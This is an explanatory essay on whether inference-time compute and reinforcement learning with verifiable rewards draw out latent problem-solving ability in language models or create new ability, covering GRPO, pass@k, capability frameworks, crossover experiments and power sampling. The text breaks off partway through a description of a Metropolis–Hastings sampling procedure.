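# Does inference-time compute reveal latent ability or create new ability?

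## Inference-time compute and the meanings of ability

Inference-time compute is the computation a language model uses while it works on a task, after its training has finished. A model can use more of it by writing ten pages of working before it answers a mathematics problem, or by attempting the same problem a hundred times. Both methods tend to help the model solve more problems, and developers have come to depend on this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, attributes a growing share of recent improvements to inference-time compute and to training that follows the main training run. Earlier improvements came largely from using bigger models, more data and more computing power in the main run.

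Some researchers hold that extra computation at inference time brings out ability the model already had, while others hold that it produces problem-solving ability the model did not have before. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because people on both sides use the word "ability" in more than one sense.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Its input and output are tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same model can get a question right on one attempt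 and wrong on the next. Raising a setting called temperature makes the draws vary more, with unlikely tokens coming up more often.

Developers first set the weights by pretraining the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The base model is the starting point for a later run of reasoning training. It has usually had only pretraining, but some runs start from a model that has had further training, which limits what a before-and-after comparison can show.

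A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input for the next step, so the model can build on results it wrote earlier, and with a long chain of thought it runs its network thousands of times before answering. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) gives a short history. In 2022 researchers obtained chains of thought by prompting models to write out their steps. Later, developers trained models on long worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, producing what are called reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers when it trained R1, which it released in 2025.

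### One step of training on checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model's own attempts when an automatic check finds the answer correct. The check might compare a number with the known solution or run a program against a set of tests. GRPO is a standard algorithm for RLVR, and *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) presents the GRPO step in a form that is easy to follow with numbers.

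Take one problem and sample eight attempts at it. Suppose two are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25. Each attempt $i$ then receives an "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ the average of the group, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here $\sigma$ is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets roughly +1.73 and each wrong one roughly −0.58. The algorithm nudges the weights so that the tokens of the correct attempts become more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Then it moves on to other problems and does the same again.

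Suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight succeed. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that this is because GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group, not against an absolute standard of correctness. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems on which a model's success rate is at or near zero the "dead zone". Even if a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, a group of eight will contain no correct attempt about 92% of the time. On the hard problems in that paper, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts.

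There is some evidence that these empty groups matter in practice. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems with no correct attempt across training checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 with the model's relative performance. But a weaker model will also fail every attempt on more problems, so the correlation doesn't show whether empty groups cause weak performance or result from it.

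Much of the suspicion about RLVR comes from this mechanism. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) infers from it that a model is constrained by its initial capability, since it learns only from attempts it can already make. This doesn't necessarily follow, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. What it learns on problems it sometimes solves could raise its chances on a problem it has never solved, perhaps enough for it to start solving that problem and learning from it. Only experiments can show whether this happens, and how often.

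### Ways of spending an inference budget

An inference budget is the amount of inference-time compute available for one task, measured in tokens, attempts, hours or money. Two budgets of the same size can be used in very different ways.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, picture all the texts a model could write as a tree, in which each unfinished text branches into its possible continuations. Serial compute extends a single branch into a longer line of reasoning. Parallel compute generates many complete branches independently and then picks one, for instance by majority vote or with a verifier, which is anything that can tell a correct attempt from an incorrect one. Search methods score unfinished branches and devote the compute to the promising ones. A serial attempt that goes wrong early can recover only if the model revises its reasoning later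 in the same branch. Parallel attempts each start afresh, but none can build on another's results.

A total token count can hide whether a model made several separate attempts or produced one long chain. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) therefore counts total tokens separately from sequential tokens, which must be generated one after another. Sixteen parallel attempts of 5,000 tokens each use 80,000 total tokens but only 5,000 sequential tokens, while a single chain of 80,000 tokens uses 80,000 of each.

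Longer attempts are not always more accurate. On the harder problems in the same study, Qwen3-32B was right on 45% of its longer attempts and 22% of its shorter ones, while DeepSeek's R1 was right on 48% of its longer attempts and 61% of its shorter ones. This comparison did not fix the length of the attempts, so it shows only how length and accuracy were correlated in each model, not how R1 would perform if it had to stop sooner.

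A model can also use its compute budget on tools and feedback, for example by running code, reading the error message and trying again. This brings in information from outside the model, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the computation. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this in which a critic that knows the right answer comments on each wrong attempt without revealing the answer. A model that succeeds on its third try under these conditions has had extra computation, but it has also learned that its first two answers were wrong.

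Smaller interventions raise the same difficulty. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) studied scaffolds, the programs around a model that feed it inputs and carry out its actions. A scaffold that asked a coding agent to stop and report difficulties used more computation than the plain setup in every comparison, on two sets of puzzle environments. Extra inference could therefore plausibly explain part of the gain, but the paper does not call it the cause, partly because an agent that does better also gets further and so has more work to do.

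### Pass@k

The usual yardstick for parallel compute is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is the single-attempt success rate. If that rate is $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Small differences in $p$ turn into very large differences in pass@k:

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
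|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.03% | 1% |

If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With an average of one success in 10,000, that chance falls to about 2.5%.

In an experiment nobody knows $p$, and pass@k has to come from a finite number of samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an estimator for this. Draw $n$ samples, at least as many as $k$, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

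$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. Averaging the result over problems gives the benchmark score. Putting the observed rate $c/n$ into the first formula instead gives a biased estimate that is too low on average. With 2 correct samples out of 200, that method gives a pass@100 of 63%, while the unbiased estimator gives 75%.

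Chen and colleagues introduced Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on public code, and tested it on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. But this measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, even if nobody could have picked out the correct one. For a variant of Codex with further training, at least one of 100 samples was correct on 77.5% of the problems. When the experimenters submitted only the sample with the highest average probability per token, the figure fell to 44.5%, so the other 33 points depended on having the tests to identify a correct sample.

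A pass@k score depends on the sampling settings. For one smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts help when only one has to succeed. An average over problems also doesn't show how success is spread across them. If one model always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the rest, and a second model solves every problem half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%.

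### Three senses of "the model can solve this"

In the weakest sense, a model can solve a problem if it has a nonzero probability of producing a solution. This definition excludes almost nothing. The network gives every token a probability above zero, so plain sampling could produce any text of finite length, including a correct proof of any provable theorem whose proof fits in the output. (Some sampling programs discard unlikely tokens, which reduces some of these probabilities to zero, but that is a property of the program, not the weights.) Experiments also cannot refute the claim that a model can solve a problem in this sense, since a hundred failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. Even blind guessing meets the definition. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random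 guesser is right once in a thousand tries on average and has a pass@256 of about 23%.

A more useful sense of ability is success within a number of attempts, or a length of reasoning, that someone would actually pay for. Ability in this sense depends on prices and, for parallel attempts, on a verifier. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), a philosophical paper, distinguishes what a model can do from what a user can do with it. For example, a model with a 1% success rate will very likely produce a correct proof somewhere in 256 attempts, but a user without an automatic proof checker would still have to find it among 256 documents, most of them wrong.

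The most demanding sense is reliable success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) measures it with pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each attempt will succeed on three out of three only about 42% of the time. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for products whose users expect the same result every time. The two measures can differ greatly. At a success rate of 1%, pass@256 is 92%, while the chance of succeeding twice in a row is 0.01%.

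Many claims about latent ability mix these senses. Latent ability is ability a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting with little inference-time compute, and elicitation is getting the model to show it. People who say a base model "could already" solve a problem usually mean that it succeeds a few times in hundreds of attempts, while people who deny this usually mean that it fails on the first attempt, so both can be right about the same model.

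Chen and colleagues define a model as capable of a task if it has the "possibly latent" capacity to perform it. A sufficient sign is that the model performs the task after prompting, training on far less data than pretraining used, or some other technique that harnesses latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". Applying that last criterion requires already knowing whether a technique harnesses existing capabilities or adds new ones, which is the question in dispute for RLVR.

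### Two questions

People often confuse whether training a model to reason adds ability with whether using more compute at run time adds ability to a fixed model. To answer the first question, we compare a base model with the model that RLVR made from it, on the same compute budget, while the second requires testing one model on different budgets with its weights unchanged. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that pure scaling at run time does not save its results in any reusable state of the model. Anything a larger budget adds therefore lasts for only one task.

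A comparison that changes both the model and the budget answers neither question by itself. Balachandran and colleagues compared the best of five attempts by conventional models with the average single attempt by reasoning models. On 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle, OpenAI's conventional model GPT-4o rose from 13% on average to 35% with the best of five attempts, far below the 96% that the reasoning model o3-mini averaged. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o rose from 48% to 74%, close to o3-mini's 78%. The GPQA result is weak evidence that four extra attempts and a perfect verifier can nearly make up for the lack of reasoning training, because each question has four options and five blind guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. The 3SAT result is harder to attribute to guessing, since those answers are open-ended, but it still compares two different products,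 not one model before and after training.

The questions are also hard to separate because reasoning training usually teaches a model to write longer chains of thought. Pass@k fixes the number of attempts but not the amount of computation, so when a base model and the reasoning model trained from it each get 256 attempts, the trained one may well use several times as many tokens.

The answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. RLVR might only make a model write long chains of thought that it could have written before RLVR, while those chains let it reach solutions that it could not have reached in a short answer.

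### Capability and affordance

An evaluator has to decide whether a model's inference-time compute budget is part of its ability or its circumstances. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from the AI auditing organisation Apollo Research, offers the most explicit vocabulary for this distinction. It defines an affordance as a resource or opportunity in the environment, such as internet access, that lets a system influence the world. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* adds that affordances determine which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express in its current situation.

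Capabilities can then be divided into three kinds. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its current situation. For example, six-digit addition is a reachable capability for a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers itself but can browse the web to find a calculator. More affordances therefore enlarge the contextual and reachable capabilities but do not change the absolute ones.

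An inference budget is hard to classify in this framework. One of the framework's examples is a trained model in cold storage, which has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot but lacks the contextual capability until someone loads and runs it. Running the model is thus a matter of circumstances, and running it for longer seems to be one too, which would make the budget an affordance. Yet Sharkey and colleagues also hold that a different prompt gives a system different absolute capabilities, even with the same weights, because the system then implements a different function. They count chain-of-thought prompts among the things that make a system more capable. A chain of thought that the model writes is text in its context, like a prompt, so by that reasoning a budget large enough to write one changes the system's absolute capabilities.

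The framework does not resolve the tension. It classes a filter that blocks chain-of-thought prompts as a guardrail, and guardrails limit affordances. But it also divides scaffolding into programs, which affect affordances, and prompts, which shape capabilities. This is a minor fault in a document from 2023, before reasoning models were on sale. Still, the definitions alone are not enough to classify an inference-time compute budget.

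### The positions

According to the sharpening view, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) shifts probability towards solutions the base model already produces and adds no new ones. The best-known evidence for this view is the crossover, the number of attempts beyond which the base model's pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) exceeds the trained model's. According to the opposing view, RLVR with enough training on suitable problems yields solutions the base model would not reach with any feasible amount of inference compute.

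One side holds that a model's weights determine what it can do, and that more inference-time compute only gives existing ability more chances to appear. The other side holds that a long chain of thought lets the same weights carry out computations they cannot complete in a short answer. This second claim has both theoretical and experimental support.

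## The case that reasoning training only makes existing solutions easier to find

The suspicion that reinforcement learning adds no new solutions predates today's reasoning models. In February 2024, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, and plotted their model's pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model did better with few attempts, but the earlier version soon overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its fundamental capabilities. This early test covered only one instruction-tuned model (one already trained to follow instructions) and two mathematics benchmarks.

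A year later Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran the comparison on many more models and tasks. Their paper became the standard reference for the sharpening view. In its strongest form, that view starts from the fact that a model learning only from its own attempts never gets a reward for a solution it never writes. If that limit matters in practice, a base model with enough attempts should solve whatever the trained model solves. If new solutions come from somewhere else, such as a stronger model, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model can't, even with many attempts.

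### The crossing curves

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used four base models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. They compared each with a version that another group had trained with GRPO on two sets of school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. For coding and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had instruction tuning or, in one case, training on solutions from DeepSeek's R1, so those comparisons show what RLVR does to models trained beyond pretraining.

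Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt (about twice that for the largest coding model). They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, drawing each token only from the most likely ones that together held 95% of the probability. They took 128 samples per problem on the larger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems, AMC23 and AIME24.

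The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts, or about 24 of the 272 problems. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with especially strong results on AIME24, started up to about 30 points ahead of their base models, which still overtook them. The pattern was much the same for code and visual mathematics. The coding result deserves extra weight because a program has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests by luck.

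A crossover only compares totals, though. If a trained model gained ten problems and lost twenty, the base model would solve more overall, even though training had added ten. Comparing which problems each model solved is more informative. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, the 7B base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

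In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison on a larger scale, with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem. One of their trained models was ProRL, a 1.5B model produced by an unusually long RLVR run on a starting model that had already learned from R1's solutions. Out of about 3,400 problems, both models solved 2,400, the starting model alone solved 163 and ProRL alone solved 36. Every text model they report lost more problems than it gained, sometimes by a small margin. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14B model, lost 23 and gained 16.

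Some of these gains and losses must be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing every time in a run of 8,192 attempts, and the problem then looks unsolvable. For reasons like this, researchers have since re-tested crossovers statistically. Still, the overall pattern is close to what the sharpening view predicts, with a large shared set of solved problems, few gains and rather more losses.

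Wu and colleagues also show how testing a model with too few attempts can mislead. On a set of dice puzzles, ProRL's starting model scored 0% with four attempts, 48% with 1,024 and 100% with 8,192. ProRL reached 100% with 32. Anyone who had stopped at four attempts would have concluded that training had created a new ability. But on boxnet, a box-moving puzzle, ProRL still led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts.

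Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for such exceptions. Training may have made several partly reliable operations succeed together more often, or it may have taught the model to put its answers in the format the checker accepts. They tried to limit the second effect by clarifying the prompts and accepting alternative formats, because ProRL had trained on puzzles of this kind and its starting model had not.

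### What happens during training

Comparing finished models leaves open when the losses occur. Yue and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it at intervals on those problems and on 821 others from the same source. With GRPO the results were as follows, in percent:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
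|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

First-attempt success more than quadruples on the training problems, while pass@256 falls by three points. Yue and colleagues interpret this as a narrowing of what the model can solve. But from step 300 to step 450, the model improves by 9 points on the training problems and by only 1 on the held-out ones, where pass@256 falls fastest. With batches of 128 problems, the model sees each of the 2,000 training problems almost 29 times in 450 steps. Part of the late decline could therefore be overfitting to a small problem set, which a larger set might avoid.

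The decline also isn't universal. Yue and colleagues compared six RLVR algorithms, and on the held-out problems three of them finished level with the base model or slightly above it at 256 attempts (69.2% to 69.7%, against 69.1%). On MATH500, a benchmark from outside the training source, all six finished slightly above. If the base model ever overtakes the trained models in these cases, it does so beyond 256 attempts. The differences are tiny, and MATH500 leaves little room for improvement because the base model already reaches 96.2%. But these results don't fit the paper's summary that base models overtake trained ones on all benchmarks.

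Loss of variety explains only part of the gap between the trained and base models at large k. Training makes a model's outputs less varied, and varied attempts help when k is large, so Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs matched the base model's in entropy, a measure of variety. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training, up from 8, also helped a little but didn't remove the crossover, though limited resources kept this test to 220 steps. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, even though such a penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's range.

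In the same experiments, Yue and colleagues subtract a trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256 and call the result the sampling efficiency gap. On the held-out problems, the gap was more than 40 points for all six algorithms. The best trained model solved 28% of the problems on the first attempt, while the base model found a correct answer to 69% within 256 attempts. Even if training only makes existing solutions easier to find, better algorithms could therefore produce much stronger models without adding any new solutions. However, the 69% assumes a perfect verifier and includes any lucky answers.

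### Checking that the base model's successes are real

Lucky answers are a serious problem on AIME24, where guessing uniformly at random 1,024 times per problem would hit the right answer on about 19 of the 30 problems. Language models don't guess uniformly, but some of their correct answers could still be lucky, so a list of solved problems isn't enough to show what a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning by hand to check whether it was correct. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, they looked at problems that a model got right on some attempts but fewer than 5% of them. The base model had 25 such problems, and it produced a correct chain of thought in at least one attempt on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of 25. In visual mathematics, both models produced valid reasoning on 7 of 8 problems.

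For AIME24, the researchers removed problems that seemed guessable. They asked the base model for answers without any working and dropped the problems it got right at a low but nonzero rate. The pass@k curves on the remaining 18 problems followed a similar pattern. On the hardest of these, the base model produced correct reasoning for 5 of 6 (leaving out one ambiguous case) and the trained model for 4 of 6.

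This is decent evidence that rare successes often rest on real reasoning, and that the base model's are no more suspect than the trained model's. The evidence is thinner where it matters most, since it includes only half a dozen AIME problems. It is also hard for readers to judge the standard of correctness. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct examples, and one of them, which counts the residents of a town who own four kinds of object, reaches the right answer through two arithmetic errors that cancel. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, then writes 805 where it should have 905. The method is sound, so whether this counts as being able to solve the problem depends on how strict the standard is.

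They also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. Their measure was perplexity, which for a response $Y$ of $T$ tokens to a problem $x$ is

$$\text{PPL}(Y \mid x) = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token after reading the problem and the tokens before it. Lower perplexity means that the model finds the text less surprising, token by token. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random, drew 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained model, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's responses fell among the least surprising of the base model's own. From this they infer that the base model is highly likely to generate such responses.

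The test covers only two problems. A more serious weakness is that perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a single step that the base model would almost never take. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 1.4%, so the solution can have an ordinary perplexity even though the base model would practically never find it. This evidence therefore falls well short of showing that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Comparing which problems the models solve supports the claim better, though it doesn't examine the paths to the solutions.

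### The contrast with distillation

Large-k comparisons don't favour base models whatever the training, and they can detect an expansion of ability when there is one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models derived from it: Oat-Zero, trained with RLVR, and a version that DeepSeek had trained by distillation, on long solutions written by the stronger model R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve was clearly above the base model's at every number of attempts they tested.

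Wu and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate given solutions and another with DAPO, an RLVR algorithm. On Minerva, the base model solved 63% of problems within 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model 67% and the DAPO model 55%. On a set of olympiad problems, the figures were 78%, 82% and 73%. These results make it harder to argue that any further training on mathematics would produce a crossover.

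The difference makes sense given how the two methods work. Training on a teacher's solution raises the probability of every token in it, including steps the student would hardly ever take on its own. RLVR can reinforce such a step only after the model takes it. But the contrast is little evidence of where the teacher got its reasoning. R1 is a far larger model that had reinforcement learning of its own, and its solutions may reflect abilities from its larger base model, from that training or from both. Distillation shows that a 7B model can learn more than RLVR has taught it, but RLVR may still have created something new in the teacher.

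### The argument from support

The theoretical argument behind the sharpening view concerns a model's support, meaning the set of correct solutions to which it gives a probability above zero. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the base model produces solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the same probability after RLVR. Wu and colleagues state as a theorem that, for training on the model's own samples,

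$$\text{supp}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) \subseteq \text{supp}(q(\cdot \mid x)).$$

If the base model gives a solution a probability of exactly zero, the model never samples it, so the checker never rewards it and its probability stays at zero. The trained model's pass@k therefore cannot exceed the base model's in the limit of unlimited attempts.

Taken literally, the theorem rules out nothing that a real model might learn. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its strict conditions rarely hold, because real models give no token a probability of exactly zero. The corollary also becomes trivial, because with unlimited attempts both models solve every problem.

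The useful version of the argument depends on training drawing a finite number of samples. Wu and colleagues define an empirical support that contains only solutions more probable than some small cutoff, such as one in 10,000. Training is unlikely to sample anything below the cutoff. In the runs by Yue and colleagues, which used 128 problems per step, 8 attempts per problem and 450 steps, each of the 2,000 training problems got about 230 attempts. A solution whose probability stays at one in 10,000 per attempt would have about a 2.3% chance of appearing even once.

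That chance needn't stay steady, however, since what the model learns on easier problems can carry over to harder ones. Wu and colleagues allow for a drift of this kind, in which solutions that start out with negligible probability gain more over time. They try to limit it with a second theorem. For a solution $y'$ outside the empirical support, the probability after the next update satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid x) \le \gamma + (1-\gamma)\, e^{\beta}\left(\tau + \sqrt{2\delta}\right).$$

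Here $\gamma$ is the share of deliberate exploration in the update, $\beta$ is how strongly reward shifts the probabilities, $\tau$ is the cutoff for rare solutions, and $\delta$ is the limit on how far the model has moved from the base model, measured by KL divergence. Wu and colleagues conclude that without much exploration, solutions outside the empirical support stay negligible.

The bound is looser than this conclusion suggests. With no exploration, a $\beta$ near zero, a cutoff of one in 10,000 and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the right-hand side is about 14%, so the theorem would allow a solution's probability to rise from one in 10,000 to about one in seven. Lowering the limit to about 1% requires a $\delta$ of about 0.00005. Many training recipes put no explicit limit on $\delta$. Yue and colleagues, for example, removed the penalty for drift from all six algorithms in their main comparison.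 The finite-sample argument therefore gives a good reason to expect that rare solutions will often stay rare, but it doesn't prove that they must.

### Sharpening and hidden knowledge

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how training can help so much even if it adds no solutions. It studies a purer case, in which a model improves using only its own judgement of its responses. Without an outside check, such training cannot create information the model lacks, as implied by the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory.

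Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can have knowledge that takes a lot of computation to extract. Models are often better at recognising a good response than at producing one. For example, it is easy to compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response is intractable in the worst case. Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" to mean shifting a model towards the responses it rates highest itself, which is narrower than the sense at issue for RLVR.

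In tests of seven models on six tasks, researchers drew 50 responses to each prompt at run time and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This often beat the usual method of taking the likeliest token at every step. Training a model on responses selected this way then preserved some of the gain without repeating the search for each prompt. On this view, reasoning training does the search in advance, which can be very useful even if the model could already produce every solution the search finds.

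RLVR differs from this pure case because its checker provides outside information, up to one bit per verdict of right or wrong. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't rule out that the model learns something new. RLVR still shares sharpening's main limit, coverage, which means that the starting model must give good responses enough probability for sampling to find them. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage matters for methods that select and imitate the model's own samples, but also that reinforcement learning can get around this limit by deliberately exploring the space of responses.

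### Why training loses solutions

Pure sharpening would not produce a crossover. Wu and colleagues work out the ideal case, in which training raises the expected reward while changing the base model's probabilities as little as possible. Let $c$ be the base model's total probability of answering a problem correctly. The ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor,

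$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{1 - c + e^{\beta}c},$$

which is never less than 1 and approaches $1/c$ as $\beta$ grows. Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, with 0.9% from a routine method and 0.1% from an unusual one. In the limit the model is always right, using the routine method 90% of the time and the unusual one 10%. Both have become a hundred times more likely, and pass@k has not fallen for any k. Real training does lose problems, so it must depart from this ideal.

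*AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes the narrowing as established and traces it to the way RLVR samples. A method that appears often in the model's attempts gets most of the reinforcement. If three of eight attempts succeed by the routine method and one by an unusual method, all four get the same advantage, so the routine method gets three times the total reinforcement. In many groups of attempts, the unusual method won't appear at all, and it then loses probability as the others gain.

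This cannot be the whole explanation, because pass@k on a single problem depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. Shifting probability from one correct method to another doesn't change that total. The loss must occur on some other problem, where the routine method fails and the unusual one would have worked. Yue and colleagues illustrate their finding with two problems much like these. Training makes the correct path more likely on the first, but on the second the model no longer finds the correct path that its base model had.

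Xu and colleagues propose an algorithm that mostly lowers the probability of wrong attempts, leaving more for all others, and that reinforces correct attempts most strongly on problems with few successes. They report higher accuracy and better pass@k at large k on five mathematics benchmarks. To the extent that this works, the narrowing comes from how current algorithms weight their samples and is not inherent to reinforcement learning. This would show that training can avoid losing existing solutions, but not that it adds new ones.

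### How far the authors take the claim

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RLVR methods. They accept that even random tokens would include a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so they base their argument on the base model succeeding with 128 or 1,024 attempts, which people can actually run. They leave open whether more training could eventually make a model surpass its base model, and supporters of the opposing view have since tried much longer training runs.

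Reinforcement learning has found new strategies before, most famously in Go, where a program trained from scratch surpassed the best human players. Yue and colleagues give two reasons why language may be different. First, there are vastly more possible responses than possible moves, so a model trained from scratch would almost never earn a reward. Second, pretraining solves this problem by steering the model towards sensible text, but it also keeps the model near what it already knows, because most departures from that are nonsense and earn no reward. One remedy they mention is to distil first and then apply RLVR, which gives the training a better starting point.

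They also name continued scaling, better exploration and multi-turn interaction as possible ways past the limit. In the RLVR they studied, the model writes one complete attempt and is graded once. An agent that gets feedback between attempts may write solutions that its base model would almost never reach from the problem alone.

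## Drawing reasoning from a base model without further training

Sampling a base model hundreds of times can show that it sometimes produces correct solutions, but finding them still requires a verifier. A more demanding test of latent ability is whether the base model, with its weights unchanged and more computation per answer, can make its single final answer as accurate as that of its RLVR-trained version. If it can, the base model could already reach that accuracy with the extra computation. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) ran this test using power sampling, which needs no verifier or training data.

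### The power distribution

Power sampling takes the sharpening view at its word. If RLVR only moves probability towards texts that the base model already finds likely, it should be possible to write down a sharpened distribution and sample from it directly. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base model gives to a complete text $x$. Karan and Du aim to draw each text with probability

$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

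where the sum runs over all possible texts and makes the probabilities add up to 1. They mostly use $\alpha = 4$. If one text is twice as likely as another under the base model, it becomes 16 times as likely under this power distribution.

Lowering the temperature to $1/\alpha$ looks like the same operation, but it raises the probability of each next token to the power $\alpha$, one token at a time, without regard to what can follow. The power distribution applies the exponent to whole texts. A small example, adapted from one by Karan and Du, shows how much this matters. Suppose a solution can begin with step A or step B. Step A leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%. Step B leads to six different solutions with a probability of 10% each. With $\alpha = 4$, the first step comes out as follows:

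| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of starting with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 | 16% |
| Power sampling | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006 | 98% |

Step B is the more likely first step only because it has more continuations, none of which is very likely. Low temperature therefore makes the model less likely to produce its single most likely solution, while power sampling makes it almost certain to produce that solution.

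This calculation does not depend on which solution is correct. If the most likely path is wrong, power sampling will be wrong about 98% of the time. The method can only help where the base model tends to give correct solutions a higher probability than incorrect ones.

### Proposing and accepting rewrites

There are far too many possible texts to compute the sum in the denominator. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that only needs to compare two texts at a time, so that the denominator cancels. They build an answer in blocks of 192 tokens:

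1. Extend the answer by one block, sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the answer so far and rewrite everything from there to the end of the current block.
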